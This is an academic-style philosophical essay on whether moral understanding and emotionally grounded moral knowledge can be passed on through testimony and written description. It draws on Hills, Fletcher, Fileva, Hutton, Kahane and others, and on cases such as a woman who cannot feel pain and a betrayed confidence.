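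In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett defends the view that people can gain understanding from testimony, but he sets moral understanding aside because it raises further questions. Some of his opponents hold that understanding is an intellectual achievement and that nothing taken from someone else can be one. He replies that a man who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing the stuffing understands what happened without effort, while making sense of an expert's testimony can be hard work. Other opponents point to the "a-ha" feeling of things falling into place, which no speaker can pass on. But this feeling normally comes from understanding something puzzling, and the man with the pillow may not have it.

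Hazlett's reply about abilities bears more directly on Hills. He argues that people can explain climate change because they understand it, so the ability results from understanding and is not part of it. He also denies that every ability takes practice. The chef Jacques Pépin tells cooks to touch thumb to index finger and press the muscle below the thumb, which feels like rare meat. Adding the other fingers one by one gives the firmness of medium rare, medium and well-done meat. A cook who has heard this can test a steak on the first try. The trick works, though, because Pépin directs people to a sensation they can produce in their own hands. Agnes could use it if her sense of touch is normal, but nobody can give her similar directions for finding pain.

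Hazlett also thinks that pessimists oversimplify testimony by picturing a speaker who states something and a hearer who believes it. Speakers also tell stories, point at things and use comparisons. Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense by contrasting a bomb under a table that explodes, which is only a surprise, with one that doesn't. A hearer can accept such an explanation on trust. As with a plain statement of fact, she will then give it up if the speaker turns out to be a fraud, and she can send doubters to him for the evidence and blame him if he was wrong. Hazlett grants that although a person can understand why the ice cream has gone without having seen the children take it, nobody becomes acquainted with the pangs of unrequited love by hearing about them.

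### Understanding that includes feeling

On Hills's definition, Agnes seems to understand why hurting people needlessly is wrong, although she has never felt pain. After reading the burn patients' accounts, she can explain why the nurse did wrong and work out what to say about the dentist. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) objects that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience in achieving moral understanding. Sliwa takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong.

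Laura Callahan widens the conception of understanding in another direction. As Hazlett reports her view, understanding requires emotional and motivational dispositions as well as intellectual ones, and testimony can't transmit these either. On this view, a man who explains perfectly why cruelty is wrong, but is cruel whenever it suits him, doesn't fully understand why it is wrong. Callahan thinks her conception explains the trouble with moral deference better than the traditional ones do. Slome (2021) argues against her in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*.

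Callahan's version fits the common reaction to the cruel man that he "doesn't really get it". But a doctor who becomes severely depressed may stop caring about her patients, and about everything else, while still being able to say exactly why it would be wrong to neglect them and to spot a new kind of neglect at once. It seems more accurate to say that she has stopped caring than that she has stopped understanding. Hazlett's point about abilities may apply here too, since caring could be a usual result of understanding rather than part of it. If "understanding" covers both grasping reasons and being moved by them, it also becomes harder to ask whether a written account has conveyed one without the other.

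### Fletcher on sentiments

Fletcher accepts that deference sometimes costs people understanding, but he doubts that this explains why deference seems so strange. People hardly ever form moral beliefs purely on someone's say-so. If they avoided doing so out of concern for moral understanding, nearly everyone would need at least an implicit grasp of Hills's theory and a strong wish to act with moral worth, which is unlikely. The belief itself also seems strange, whatever the person goes on to do. "It's on 21st street. Ruth told me" is a normal thing to say, but "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke or a roundabout report of Ruth's opinion. People suspect that the speaker doesn't quite believe it, or believes it half-heartedly and will soon stop.

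He finds the same oddness in two areas where moral worth isn't at stake: beauty and a person's own good, which philosophers call the prudential. "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me" sounds wrong in much the same way. People often defer to doctors, but mostly about how to become healthier. It would be strange to defer to a doctor on whether one is better off giving up athletic achievement for somewhat better health, or to accept on a friend's word that knowledge is not worth having for its own sake.

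Fletcher argues that aesthetic deference is at least as odd when someone has seen the painting, so the need to see a painting before judging it doesn't explain the oddness. An example is a visitor who looks at a painting, is left cold, and announces that it is beautiful because a critic said so. These judgements are also normative, meaning that they concern how things ought to be or what is worth caring about, but that alone doesn't explain the oddness either. Some philosophers count claims about what words mean and what people know as normative, yet nobody minds hearing "*Soñoliento* means sleepy. Ruth told me."

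Fletcher holds that moral, aesthetic and prudential judgements are all closely tied to attitudes such as anger, admiration, pleasure and valuing. He calls the moral attitudes sentiments and describes them as desire-like in that, unlike beliefs, they can't be true or false. He gives three reasons for his central claim, that such attitudes are at least difficult to form on the basis of pure, direct testimony.

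Sentiments respond to features that their object appears to have. People resent a flatmate for leaving the washing-up, or a driver for the danger he caused. A woman who hears only that somebody's cousin did something immoral has nothing specific to be angry about, and doesn't know whether anger, disgust or contempt is the right response. People also experience their sentiments as deserved by their object. Someone disgusted by a man's discriminatory behaviour feels that it calls for disgust, and takes her reaction as evidence that he acted wrongly. She will find it hard to dismiss that reaction because a friend disagrees. People also have less rational control over sentiments than over beliefs. They can't resent a stranger at will, even to prevent a disaster. Anger often fades when a person learns that the other was acting in self-defence, but guilt and blame can outlast the belief that supported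 them. Fletcher compares this to a food critic assuring someone that a dish she finds disgusting is delicious. She may believe him and still be disgusted.

This explains the oddness of deference in different ways depending on what moral judgements are. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are themselves desire-like states. If so, a person who can't form the sentiment can't make the judgement, and purely deferential moral judgement is difficult or impossible. Hybrid theorists hold that a moral judgement combines a belief with a sentiment, in which case testimony can easily supply the belief but not the sentiment.

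Fletcher argues that a moral realist can use the same idea. Suppose that to judge an action wrong is to believe that resentment of the person who did it would be fitting. Whether resentment is fitting might be a fact that does not depend on how anyone feels, and a reliable friend could tell someone about it. A man who learns from a friend that the death penalty is wrong may then know that blame is fitting but feel none, so his feelings don't match his belief. Similarly, someone who has only been told that Colin is admirable may believe and even know it without admiring him. Realists who accept this account of moral judgement therefore have an answer to McGrath's puzzle. Realists who deny any connection between moral judgements and sentiments can't give this answer, and Fletcher thinks they will have the most trouble with the puzzle.

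The claim about sentiments may be too strong. If a man's sister rings to say that his business partner has done something unforgivable, and the line goes dead, he may well be furious before he learns anything else. Fletcher denies that people can rationally form the attitude on these grounds alone, not that they ever form it. He could add that the man is filling in the details from what he knows of his partner. But the man isn't obviously irrational. If he has good reason to believe that anger is fitting, it already seems reasonable for him to be a little angry.

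The claim also applies only to bare verdicts. Joan writes that her colleague did wrong, but she also describes the confidence, the week that followed and the condolences in the lift, and by the end of the page Martin can be angry on her behalf. On Fletcher's account, a person needs enough acquaintance to form the attitude. A good description may provide that for anger at a careless nurse, so Agnes could feel that anger without ever having felt pain.

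### Fileva's objections and her alternative

Fileva argues that none of the standard explanations accounts for the presumption against moral deference. Her main argument compares deferring to other people with relying on oneself. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save five. Philosophers have struggled for decades to explain the difference, yet few object to relying on these intuitions. If deference were inappropriate because it lacks understanding, relying on one's own unexplained intuitions should seem inappropriate too.

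Fileva treats feeling in the same way. Enoch defends deference, but suggests that it bothers people because they expect a moral judgement to be an emotional achievement, with the right feelings towards the features that make the act wrong. Fileva objects that someone can conclude from good reasons that a calamity in a distant country is terrible without being distraught about it, and nobody thinks the judgement improper. Another proposal is that a fully virtuous person wouldn't defer. Fileva replies that such a person wouldn't rely on gut feelings they can't defend either, yet people accept relying on those. Nor does she think autonomy explains the discomfort, because someone who defers still chooses whom to trust, and someone who follows an intuition without knowing its basis is hardly more in control. She concludes that people object specifically to relying on *other people's* understanding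 or feelings.

In her own explanation, Fileva claims that people in Western societies expect every adult without a serious impairment to help discover what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. She calls this collective moral governance. Everyone is supposed to contribute intuitions as well as arguments, since an honest "that seems wrong to me" may reveal a mistake others have missed. To keep people in practice, the community discourages them from answering moral questions with "Beth told me". It makes exceptions when a great deal is at stake and deferring gives the best chance of being right. Physics is different because nobody thinks polling all adults would improve it. Fileva accepts that some religious and traditional communities divide moral labour unequally and are more comfortable with deference, but she thinks they risk becoming repressive and are more likely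 to go wrong together. She quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgement all his life and can't even say that he made his own mistakes.

The argument from intuitions damages Hills's account less than it seems to. A person who reliably tells permissible rescues from impermissible ones, in new cases as well as old, has some of the abilities on Hills's list even if she can't state the reasons. Hills (2024) finds it promising to identify moral understanding with moral perception in *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, which would bring intuition and understanding closer still.

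Fileva's argument about feeling has more force against Fletcher, whose view she describes as similar to Enoch's. Fletcher accepts that people who reason for themselves can also end up with beliefs and feelings that don't match, as when someone argues herself into vegetarianism but can't bring herself to blame people who eat meat. If that mismatch doesn't make her belief improper, it can't be what makes deferring improper. Fletcher can reply that he set out to explain why a belief taken on someone's word seems odd and half-hearted, not why people disapprove of it. The new vegetarian's belief may seem a bit half-hearted too.

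Fletcher's examples are in turn hard for Fileva to explain. Nobody has a civic duty to help decide whether a painting is beautiful, so collective governance does not explain why "Ruth told me" sounds odd in that case. Fileva sets aesthetic deference aside, and it may have a separate explanation, but Fletcher's single explanation covers both moral and aesthetic deference. The cousin example is also difficult for Fileva, since it hardly matters to the community whether a stranger believes that somebody's cousin once did something immoral.

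The two accounts also differ in what they predict for communities where people routinely defer to elders or clergy. If Fileva is right, a moral belief taken on an elder's word should not seem odd there. If Fletcher is right, it should still tend to come without the matching feelings, although he notes that much religious deference is indirect, because believers share a good deal of background with the authority they consult. Neither offers evidence about this. For now it seems best to take them as explaining different things. Fletcher better explains why a moral belief taken from someone else tends to come with little feeling, and Fileva better explains why people blame someone who could have thought about a question and didn't bother.

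### Which of the four things is missing

Hills thinks that deference leaves out the ability to apply the reasons for a moral belief to new cases. Callahan adds the tendency to care and act. Fletcher also focuses on caring, and thinks that a person who defers lacks the anger or blame that would normally go with the belief. If non-cognitivism is true, she also lacks the moral judgement itself, because making one requires the sentiment. Fileva does not think the fault lies in lacking any of these four things, because someone who defers might feel strongly about the answer and still have left the thinking to others.

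Hardly any of these explanations mentions acquaintance with what the harm is like. Fletcher requires some awareness of what the wrongdoer did, but not of how it felt to the victim. Sliwa comes closest, with her remark about first-personal experience. So on most of these views, Agnes would lack nothing that matters for moral judgement if she had the verdict, used the reasons and was angry at the nurse.

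## What emotions are said to teach about harm and trust

Fletcher and Callahan treat anger at the careless nurse as something that normally goes with understanding or believing that she did wrong. Many philosophers of emotion think the anger can also lead to the belief. A visitor who walks in as the nurse tears off the dressing may get angry first, and believe that the nurse did wrong because of the anger. If people can gain moral knowledge this way, how much of it a written account can preserve depends on what the anger contributes.

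Most of these philosophers pair each kind of emotion with a way of being good or bad: fear with danger, anger with offence, guilt with one's own wrongdoing, admiration with excellence. An emotion is fitting if its object has the matching property. An emotion also needs another mental state to supply its object, since nobody can fear a dog without seeing, remembering, imagining or at least thinking of one. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni call this state the emotion's cognitive base. Philosophers disagree about what the emotion adds to it.

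### Emotions as perceptions of value

On the perceptual model, the emotion adds an experience of the value itself. Someone who sees a red apple on a table can reasonably believe it is there without further argument, unless she has a reason to distrust her eyes, such as having just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms. Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, describe a parallel view of emotions. Sam notices a dog with big teeth behaving erratically and feels afraid. In his fear the dog seems threatening, and this is enough to justify his belief that it is a threat, unless he has a reason to distrust the fear.

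If this is right, Joan had a kind of evidence that she can't pass on in a letter. She can write that she felt betrayed in the lift, but Martin then has only a report of her experience, like someone who hears about a car crash from an eyewitness. He can know that her colleague wronged her, but only on her word.

The loss may be smaller than it looks, because Martin can get angry as he reads. If Joan's anger was an experience of the wrong, his presumably could be too. The same goes for Agnes's anger at the nurse. So the perceptual model implies a serious loss mainly for readers who can't feel the emotion at all, or who aren't moved by the writing.

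The main difficulty for the model is that people ask for reasons for emotions. If a man asks his neighbour why she thinks there is a yellow station wagon in the street, "I can see one" is a sufficient answer. If he asks why she thinks a remark was offensive and she says that she is angry about it, he will want to know why she is angry. In *From Justified Emotions to Justified Evaluative Judgements*, Deonna and Teroni (2012) conclude that emotions, unlike perceptions, need to be justified.

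### Emotions that rest on reasons

If a person's anger at a remark is justified by an earlier, well-founded judgement that the remark was offensive, then infants and animals could never have justified emotions, and her anger could not be what led her to the judgement. Deonna and Teroni see no good evidence that people have intuitions of offensiveness that could justify their anger instead, and a woman who could only say that she had intuited an offence would not convince anyone who thought the remark harmless.

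On one account, an emotion is justified if and only if the properties the person is aware of, or seems to be aware of, make up an instance of the matching value in her situation. For fear, that value is danger. Suppose Sam is afraid of a dog that has big teeth and is behaving erratically. Those properties make up the danger at that moment, so Sam's fear is justified if he is aware of them, even if he has not thought of the word "dangerous".

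Joan's anger rests partly on her belief that her colleague passed on the news. Deonna and Teroni hold that when an emotion rests on a belief, one can also ask whether the belief is justified. If the woman in the lift could just as easily have heard from someone at the clinic, Joan's anger is poorly justified, however strongly she feels it. Martin can judge this from her letter, perhaps better than she can. He also needs to know what she cares about. Deonna and Teroni describe a man whose pride in a girl's prize makes sense once one learns that she is his niece. Joan's distress makes more sense to a reader who knows how much she values her privacy, and she can put that in the letter too.

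So far, on this account, Joan could write down nearly everything she learns from her anger. In their later chapter, Deonna and Teroni say that emotions, on this view, are like a messenger who delivers the news with the sender's evidence but adds none of her own. If Joan's anger only passes on the justification that the facts already gave her, she could send Martin the facts without the anger.

The chapter also describes a way to resist this conclusion. People take offence when someone steps on their foot, reads their private emails, keeps them waiting for an hour at the doctor's or ignores them at work. These events have almost nothing in common physically. A person may be able to group them as offences because they all make her angry. In one example, Jane gets angry when someone steps on her foot. She would also have been angry if he had pried into her emails, but not if he had apologised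 at once or trodden on her by accident. If feelings guide people in this way, Joan can list everything that made this incident a betrayal and still be unable to list what would make the next one a betrayal. Her letter would contain the reasons for one verdict but not her ability to recognise other cases. Hills thinks deference leaves out a similar ability, but traces it to a grasp of reasons. A reader might also acquire the ability from many examples, without the anger.

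### Emotions that hold attention

Michael Brady argues that the perceptual model both overrates and underrates emotions. In a summary of his book for the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2016), he says that an emotion is never by itself a sufficient reason for a judgement of value. But emotions lead people to look for reasons, which perceptions usually don't. A man who sees a car in the outside lane just believes it is there, while a man frightened by a bull in a field keeps watching it to find out whether it is dangerous.

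*Emotional Insight*, Monteleone's review of Brady's book of the same name, describes two stages of an emotion. The first is a fast, crude appraisal that prepares the person to fight or run. The emotion then holds his attention, so that he examines the object and can correct the appraisal. A man terrified of a lion, for example, notices its claws and teeth. Until he notices them, his fear stands in for reasons he hasn't yet found. After that, his fear gives him no further reason to think the lion dangerous. If the examination goes well, he understands why the lion is dangerous, which Brady thinks is worth more than merely knowing that it is.

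Of the accounts, this one best supports the idea that writing can pass on what emotions teach. Joan felt betrayed, went over every conversation she had had with her colleague, and found her reasons. Martin can follow those reasons without feeling anything. Only the person who makes the discovery needs the feeling. Without it, Joan might have shrugged off the incident and had nothing to write about.

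An angry person tends to look for evidence that she is right to be angry. Brady accepts this and thinks that people need good habits of attention to counteract it. Monteleone goes further and argues that some emotions don't lead people towards the truth at all. A dangerous driver who gets angry when somebody honks at him is shifting the blame, and his anger helps him find excuses. Monteleone therefore doubts that emotions by their nature aim at understanding, and accepts only that they help people who already want to understand. This weaker claim seems right, since people can stay angry for years without understanding what happened any better. It also gives Martin a reason for caution, because he has the reasons Joan found while she was hurt, and she may have overlooked others, for example that her colleague mentioned the miscarriage only to ask how best to support her.

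An emotion might also change what a person means by a word. Deonna and Teroni discuss Peter Goldie's example of falling on ice. He thought the ice was dangerous both before and after the fall, but afterwards he thought of the danger in a new way, and he suspected that words might not capture the difference. Some philosophers hold that to understand "dangerous" is to understand that fear is appropriate, and that someone incapable of fear would be like a person born blind who talks about colours. Goldie's example doesn't support a claim that strong. He had felt fear before and presumably already understood the word, so the fall changed how he thought about ice. If a written warning doesn't change a reader's thinking in the same way, the reader may still know exactly what the warning means.

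### Hutton's argument that moral experiences are emotions

In *Moral Experience*, Hutton argues that if experience, rather than reasoning, ever gives people a new moral belief, they are relying on an emotion. His main example, from Richard Werner, is Fred, a utilitarian who thinks that the right act is always the one with the best overall consequences. Fred has considered the objection that his theory would sometimes justify slavery and accepted that it would. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery, and decides that slavery is plainly wrong and his theory is false. He can't have inferred this from his principles, because they implied the opposite. He also doesn't seem to have suddenly noticed an abstract truth, since he had already thought hard about slavery.

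Hutton varies the example twice. Barney starts with the same beliefs as Fred and understands what the characters are going through, but he lacks emotional empathy and feels nothing. Hutton sees no reason to expect Barney to change his mind. Wilma reads the novel on which the series was based, feels much the same horror and sorrow as Fred, and changes her mind. In these cases the moral experience occurs exactly when the emotion does, whether or not the person sees or hears anything relevant. The simplest explanation, Hutton argues, is that the emotion is the moral experience. A rival explanation is that the emotion causes a separate perception of wrongness, but this adds an extra step, and Wilma sees only words on a page.

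Hutton finds the same pattern in the case of Pius, who condemns unmarried couples until he befriends his neighbours and then learns that they aren't married. Hutton thinks the friendship could have the same effect if it developed entirely by letter.

Hutton uses Wilma and the letter-writing Pius to show that moral experience doesn't require sense perception. Wilma was never enslaved and never saw anyone who was. The two cases also suggest that a person can have a moral experience by reading. If so, the emotion can itself be the evidence, and a book can still give that evidence to a reader who is able to feel the emotion. Barney gets much less than Wilma from the same book, though Hutton allows that people like him can know moral truths through reasoning or testimony.

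One could object that Fred learned ordinary facts from *Roots*. He had agreed that slavery causes terrible suffering, but perhaps he had never grasped how terrible. Hutton can reply that learning this should only have made Fred demand greater benefits before he would accept slavery. It wouldn't explain why he gave up the theory. The reply is fair, but it means that Fred gave up the theory because of a feeling, and one may wonder whether the feeling justified such a large step.

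#### Moral judgement without apparent emotion

Mr. Jaded, a teacher Hutton invented, looks like a counterexample. He always spots rudeness but can't state any rule for it, and after years in the classroom he no longer feels anything about it. He sends pupils to the headteacher without showing any emotion.

Hutton offers two explanations. The first is that Mr. Jaded may have emotions he doesn't notice. In some experiments, psychologists showed people an emotive picture, such as one of a spider, for about 25 milliseconds, too briefly for them to be aware of it. Their hearts could speed up and they could sweat or frown, yet they often reported no feeling. The second is that he may be reasoning without realising it, perhaps by applying rules he can't put into words or by comparing each new pupil with pupils whose rudeness once made him angry.

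Both explanations are plausible, but together they make Hutton's view hard to refute. He suggests measuring a real Mr. Jaded's bodily responses, but if the instruments detected nothing, he could still say that the teacher was reasoning. The second explanation also requires Hutton to concede that Mr. Jaded can judge new cases correctly without any present feeling, by drawing on old cases. Another person might be able to draw on cases collected by other people, though she would have to trust their verdicts at first.

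McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, objects to the argument itself because people can form beliefs about the same subject on different kinds of grounds. Alice comes to believe that Hester is wearing a scarlet letter by watching a film of *The Scarlet Letter*, and Betty comes to believe it by reading the novel. Betty saw nothing scarlet, but it would be absurd to conclude that experiences of colour are not perceptual. Likewise, Wilma's changing her mind without seeing slavery doesn't show that moral experience isn't perceptual, and the difference between Fred and Barney doesn't show that it is emotional.

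McGrath still thinks that feeling gives people a special way of recognising what matters, as sight does for colour. Her example is Maria von Herbert, who had studied Kant's moral philosophy closely and wrote to him that she felt "a vast emptiness" and that nothing attracted her. McGrath supposes that Maria understood what morality requires and why, but did not experience anything as mattering. She thinks this would also have affected what Maria noticed and how readily she classified it. But McGrath also holds that people can make justified moral judgements without feeling anything, just as a person can learn the colour of a friend's shirt from a text message. This seems a better account than Hutton's of ordinary cases such as Mr. Jaded's, though it does less to explain why Fred, who already knew the relevant facts, changed his mind.

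### Whether unreliable emotions can give knowledge

If Fred's horror can overturn a carefully considered theory, other people's disgust or indignation can overturn a true one. Someone who grew up in a homophobic society may feel indignant when two men kiss in a park, though they are doing nothing wrong. Moods also cause errors. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, cites evidence that hangovers, irritating noises and perhaps foul smells affect moral emotions, but he treats it as provisional because social psychology has replication problems. A person who believed whatever her emotions suggested would form many false beliefs, and even her true ones would depend too much on luck to count as knowledge.

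Hutton accepts that emotions are unreliable, but argues that a habit of forming beliefs can be more reliable than the experiences behind it if the person ignores the experiences most likely to mislead her. Suppose Amina and Saira each have 500 visual experiences by day, 99 percent of them accurate, and 500 at night, 50 percent of them accurate. Amina believes everything she sees, so 745 of her 1,000 beliefs are true. Saira suspends judgement after dark. She forms only 500 beliefs, but 495 of them are true, so her habit is 99 percent reliable.

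With emotions, the warning sign might be embarrassment about one's own indignation. In another of Hutton's examples, 800 of Amina's 1,000 moral emotions are fitting and 200 are not. She has a negative feeling, such as embarrassment, about 160 of the unfitting ones and 40 of the fitting ones, and suspends judgement in all these cases. Of her remaining 800 beliefs, 760 are true, or 95 percent. If she also suspends judgement whenever she feels doubtful, the figure rises to about 99 percent. Other warning signs include a mood she can't explain, a clash with something she already believes, and the reactions of the people she is talking to.

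The arithmetic is correct, but the numbers are invented, and they make Amina's embarrassment an excellent warning sign. It discredits four in five of her unfitting emotions and only one in twenty of the fitting ones. If it discredited just one in five of the unfitting ones, her beliefs would be about 83 percent reliable, hardly better than her emotions. Such warning signs are also likely to miss prejudice. The man who feels indignant in the park probably grew up among people who thought indignation was the proper response, so he feels no embarrassment about it and his friends agree with him. Hutton shows how people with imperfect emotions could get moral knowledge in this way, but not how many do, and he concedes that people with badly distorted emotions or too few warning signs can't.

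Much of this checking is hard to do from a written account. Joan may know that she had hardly slept that week, or that she felt slightly ashamed of how angry she was, but Martin knows only what she chooses to mention. But he can do some checking of his own. Hutton calculates that if two people each have an independent 95 percent chance of getting a warning about an unfitting emotion, there is a 99.75 percent chance that at least one of them will get it. Martin's chance is at least partly independent of Joan's, since he wasn't in the lift and has no quarrel with her colleague, though it would be much less independent if they shared the same prejudices.

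### What betrayal might teach

Unlike the emotions discussed so far, trust can last for years without anyone noticing it. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), compares it to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted. On her account, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to the possibility of that person's ill will without expecting it. Joan gave her colleague the power to hurt her and was confident that she wouldn't use it. A man who merely relies on his alarm clock may be annoyed when it fails, but it hasn't betrayed him.

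Baier also describes trusting as leaving something one cares about with another person, who has some freedom to decide how to look after it. Joan's colleague might have had to decide what to say when their manager asked why Joan was away. This freedom can make it hard to tell whether someone has betrayed a trust or only used poor judgement.

Karen Jones, who wrote about Peter and the cooperative house, brings trust closer to emotion in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). She defines trust as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to the matter in hand, together with the expectation that that person will be moved by the thought that one is counting on her. This optimism is less a belief than a way of seeing the person, which affects what one notices about her and how one interprets it. Joan may have taken it as friendliness when her colleague told her other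 people's news, but now she would take it as a warning. Both trust and distrust can therefore survive a good deal of contrary evidence. People also can't trust someone at will, for instance because a third person has offered them money to do it.

Joan may have learned several things from the betrayal, and some are much easier to write down than others. She learned facts about her colleague, above all that the colleague repeats secrets, and Martin can know these almost as well as Joan does. She also learned some warning signs. She can describe the obvious ones, such as a habit of passing on other people's news, but she may now also react to a tone of voice that she couldn't describe.

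Joan has also learned what harm betrayal does. She can list some of it as facts: a lost friendship, weeks of going over old conversations, and silence at work. If Baier is right that people seldom notice their trust while it lasts, Joan may also have discovered how much she had depended on her colleague. She can tell Martin all this, but he still has to guess how it felt.

Joan's readiness to rely on people has changed too, and this is the hardest thing to pass on. If Jones is right, the change is not mainly in what Joan believes. That would explain why Martin could believe her whole letter and still confide in the next friendly colleague. Fletcher makes a similar point about sentiments, but it covers only bare verdicts. Only experiments can show how much a full description like Joan's changes people's willingness to trust.

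It is also unclear whether Joan's new wariness counts as knowledge. Hutton describes a backpacker, Lixin, who is suspicious of a hostel roommate's ambiguous behaviour after being mugged, swindled and treated rudely in a foreign country. Lixin's unease makes him a better judge only if his mishaps reflect how people there tend to behave, rather than bad luck. Joan now tells people at work nothing because one colleague let her down. Unless her workplace is unusually full of gossips, she has become too suspicious, and on Jones's account a few discreet colleagues may not be enough to change her mind. Martin, who has only read about the betrayal, may have a more accurate idea of how many colleagues can keep a secret, though he will probably be slower than Joan to notice one who can't.

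## Whether feeling harm gives moral knowledge that words cannot

Joan could put most of what the betrayal taught her in a letter. But several philosophers have defended claims that together suggest that feeling a harm gives people moral knowledge no description could give them. Pain is the best test, since Agnes has never felt any. The argument runs:

1. Someone who feels pain for the first time learns something.
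2. What she learns is moral, or at least bears on what people have reason to do.
3. Nobody can learn it from a description.
4. So there is some moral knowledge that nobody can get from a description.

The conclusion follows only if "what she learns" refers to the same thing in all three premises.

### What a first experience adds

Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned all the physical information there is about colour vision from a black-and-white monitor. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and most people seem to agree. In a survey cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82 percent of respondents said that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while still in the room. In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch retells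 the story with pain. In one version, Mary knows the whole physiology of pain but was born unable to feel it. She works out a cure, tries it on herself, and then burns her hand.

Agnes has books by patients, which this Mary may lack. Jackson wanted to refute physicalism, the view that all facts are physical, so he needed Mary's lessons to cover only what physical science can state. The patients also write about how things felt. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who knows the exact structure of ammonia but can't work out from it how ammonia smells. Broad thought the archangel would have to smell it or hear about the smell from someone. So even if Jackson is right, it takes a further argument to show that Agnes can't learn what pain is like from people who have felt it.

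Philosophers describe what Mary gains in three main ways. Jackson thought she learns a fact, that seeing red is like *this*. David Lewis thought she gains only abilities. His example was Vegemite, which he had never tasted. Someone who has tasted it can remember the taste, recognise it next time, imagine Vegemite ice cream and predict whether she would want a second helping. Lewis held that lessons can give people information but not abilities like these. Michael Tye now holds that Mary gains acquaintance with the colour, in roughly Russell's sense.

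Lewis's account has trouble with people who have the experience but lack the abilities. Someone who can't imagine colours would surely still know what green is like while staring at a green wall. Tye's account makes it hard to explain what people know after an experience ends, because he thinks acquaintance with a shade lasts only as long as someone is conscious of it. A person may lose it moments after looking away. A burn patient who writes his memoir ten years later, when he is no longer in pain, is then no more acquainted with the pain than Agnes is. If he still knows something moral that she doesn't, it must be something he has kept, such as a fact he learned or the ability to recall the pain.

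The first premise holds on all three accounts, since on each Agnes would gain something from burning her hand. The second is more doubtful, because being able to imagine a pain, like being able to imagine the taste of Vegemite ice cream, isn't obviously moral knowledge.

### Whether a first pain teaches anything moral

Guy Kahane thinks that feeling harm gives moral knowledge that words cannot. As Mørch reports his argument, someone who feels pain for the first time learns what pain is like, and also learns why it is bad and why people shouldn't inflict it on others. A complete physiological account of pain doesn't seem to include this moral knowledge.

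Mørch defends a related claim about what people actually do. When Mary burns her hand, she will think that she now understands why people try to avoid pain. A chemist can explain a law of chemistry by a law of physics, but someone can then ask why the law of physics holds, and at some point nobody has an answer. Mørch thinks Mary would not ask why something that feels like *this* makes people avoid it. Mørch also imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. When Maya steps barefoot on a nail, she can immediately predict from this single case that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling unless they have some other motive, such as cleaning a wound.

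The argument's second premise depends on Kahane's claim, because Mørch deliberately makes a claim that someone who denies all moral facts could accept. A person who tries heroin may come to understand from experience why addicts want more of it, but it doesn't follow that they have good reason to take it. Likewise, understanding why people avoid pain is not the same as understanding why they should avoid it, still less why they should spare other people from it.

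The obvious reply to Kahane is that Agnes already knows pain is bad. She doesn't fully understand the word "pain", but people can know things they only partly understand. Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, supports this with Tyler Burge's example of a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him it is in his ankle. The man evidently doesn't know what arthritis is, since it affects only joints, yet he now knows he has it in his ankle. In the same way, Agnes can know that pain is bad because the patients say so and because she has read how they beg for it to stop.

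Kahane could accept this and say that Agnes knows *that* pain is bad without knowing *why*. This is a better version of the claim, but Agnes also knows many of the reasons. Pain keeps people from sleeping, working and seeing their friends. A pain with none of these effects makes it easier to see what she might not know. Mørch points out that people take painkillers for headaches they know to be harmless. If a mild headache will be gone in an hour and doesn't stop anyone from doing anything, the only bad thing about it is how it feels.

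Even here, Agnes seems to understand most of it. Some patients with a rare condition report pains they have no wish to avoid. Nikola Grahek concluded from such cases that ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation and a feeling of unpleasantness, and Mørch accepts that only the unpleasantness makes people avoid pain. Agnes has never had the sensation, but she has felt sick, exhausted and bereaved, and has badly wanted those feelings to stop. If unpleasantness is what makes a headache bad, she knows why headaches are bad much as everyone else does. She may well misjudge how bad a burn is compared with a stomach bug, but the patients who have had both can correct her.

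Kahane's argument therefore applies best to someone who has never felt anything unpleasant. Herbert Feigl came close to describing such a creature in 1958, in an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His Martian has no sense of compassion or piety, but it studies people at an armistice ceremony and can predict everything they do and say there. Suppose the Martian has also never been in pain, sad or even bored. It reads the burn patients' books and accepts that pain is bad. This is what Howell calls foundational deference, because the Martian has no value of its own from which the badness of pain would follow.

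Whether the Martian can also know *why* pain is bad depends on what makes it bad. On one view, pain is bad simply because people dislike it. The Martian could then learn the whole reason from books, or at least the part that shows in what people say and do. On another view, pain is bad because of how it feels, and the Martian then knows the reason only by description. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, defends the second view against a common argument for the first. Many philosophers think that people could have the sensation of pain without disliking it, and that it then wouldn't be bad in itself. They conclude that the dislike makes it bad. Kahane replies that someone can accept both points and still hold that pain is bad because of how it feels.

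His view seems more natural, since people would normally say that they hate toothache because it feels awful, not that it is awful because they hate it. But it requires moral facts, or at least facts about what is bad. A philosopher who denies that there are such facts can say that Mary gains only a new ability to condemn or recommend, much as Lewis said about colour. Kahane answers that the way pain feels seems to compel people to recognise that it is bad. Mørch grants that this is a reply, but suspects that some opponents will find it easier to deny that pain is bad than to deny that it has power over what people do.

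### Indifference as a kind of ignorance

Kahane's argument is about people who have never felt pain, but most people who are indifferent to suffering have felt plenty of pain. Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, argues that these people are nevertheless ignorant. A torturer who has been burned is acquainted with his own past pain but not with his victim's, even if the two pains were exactly alike, because each is a separate pain that only one person has felt.

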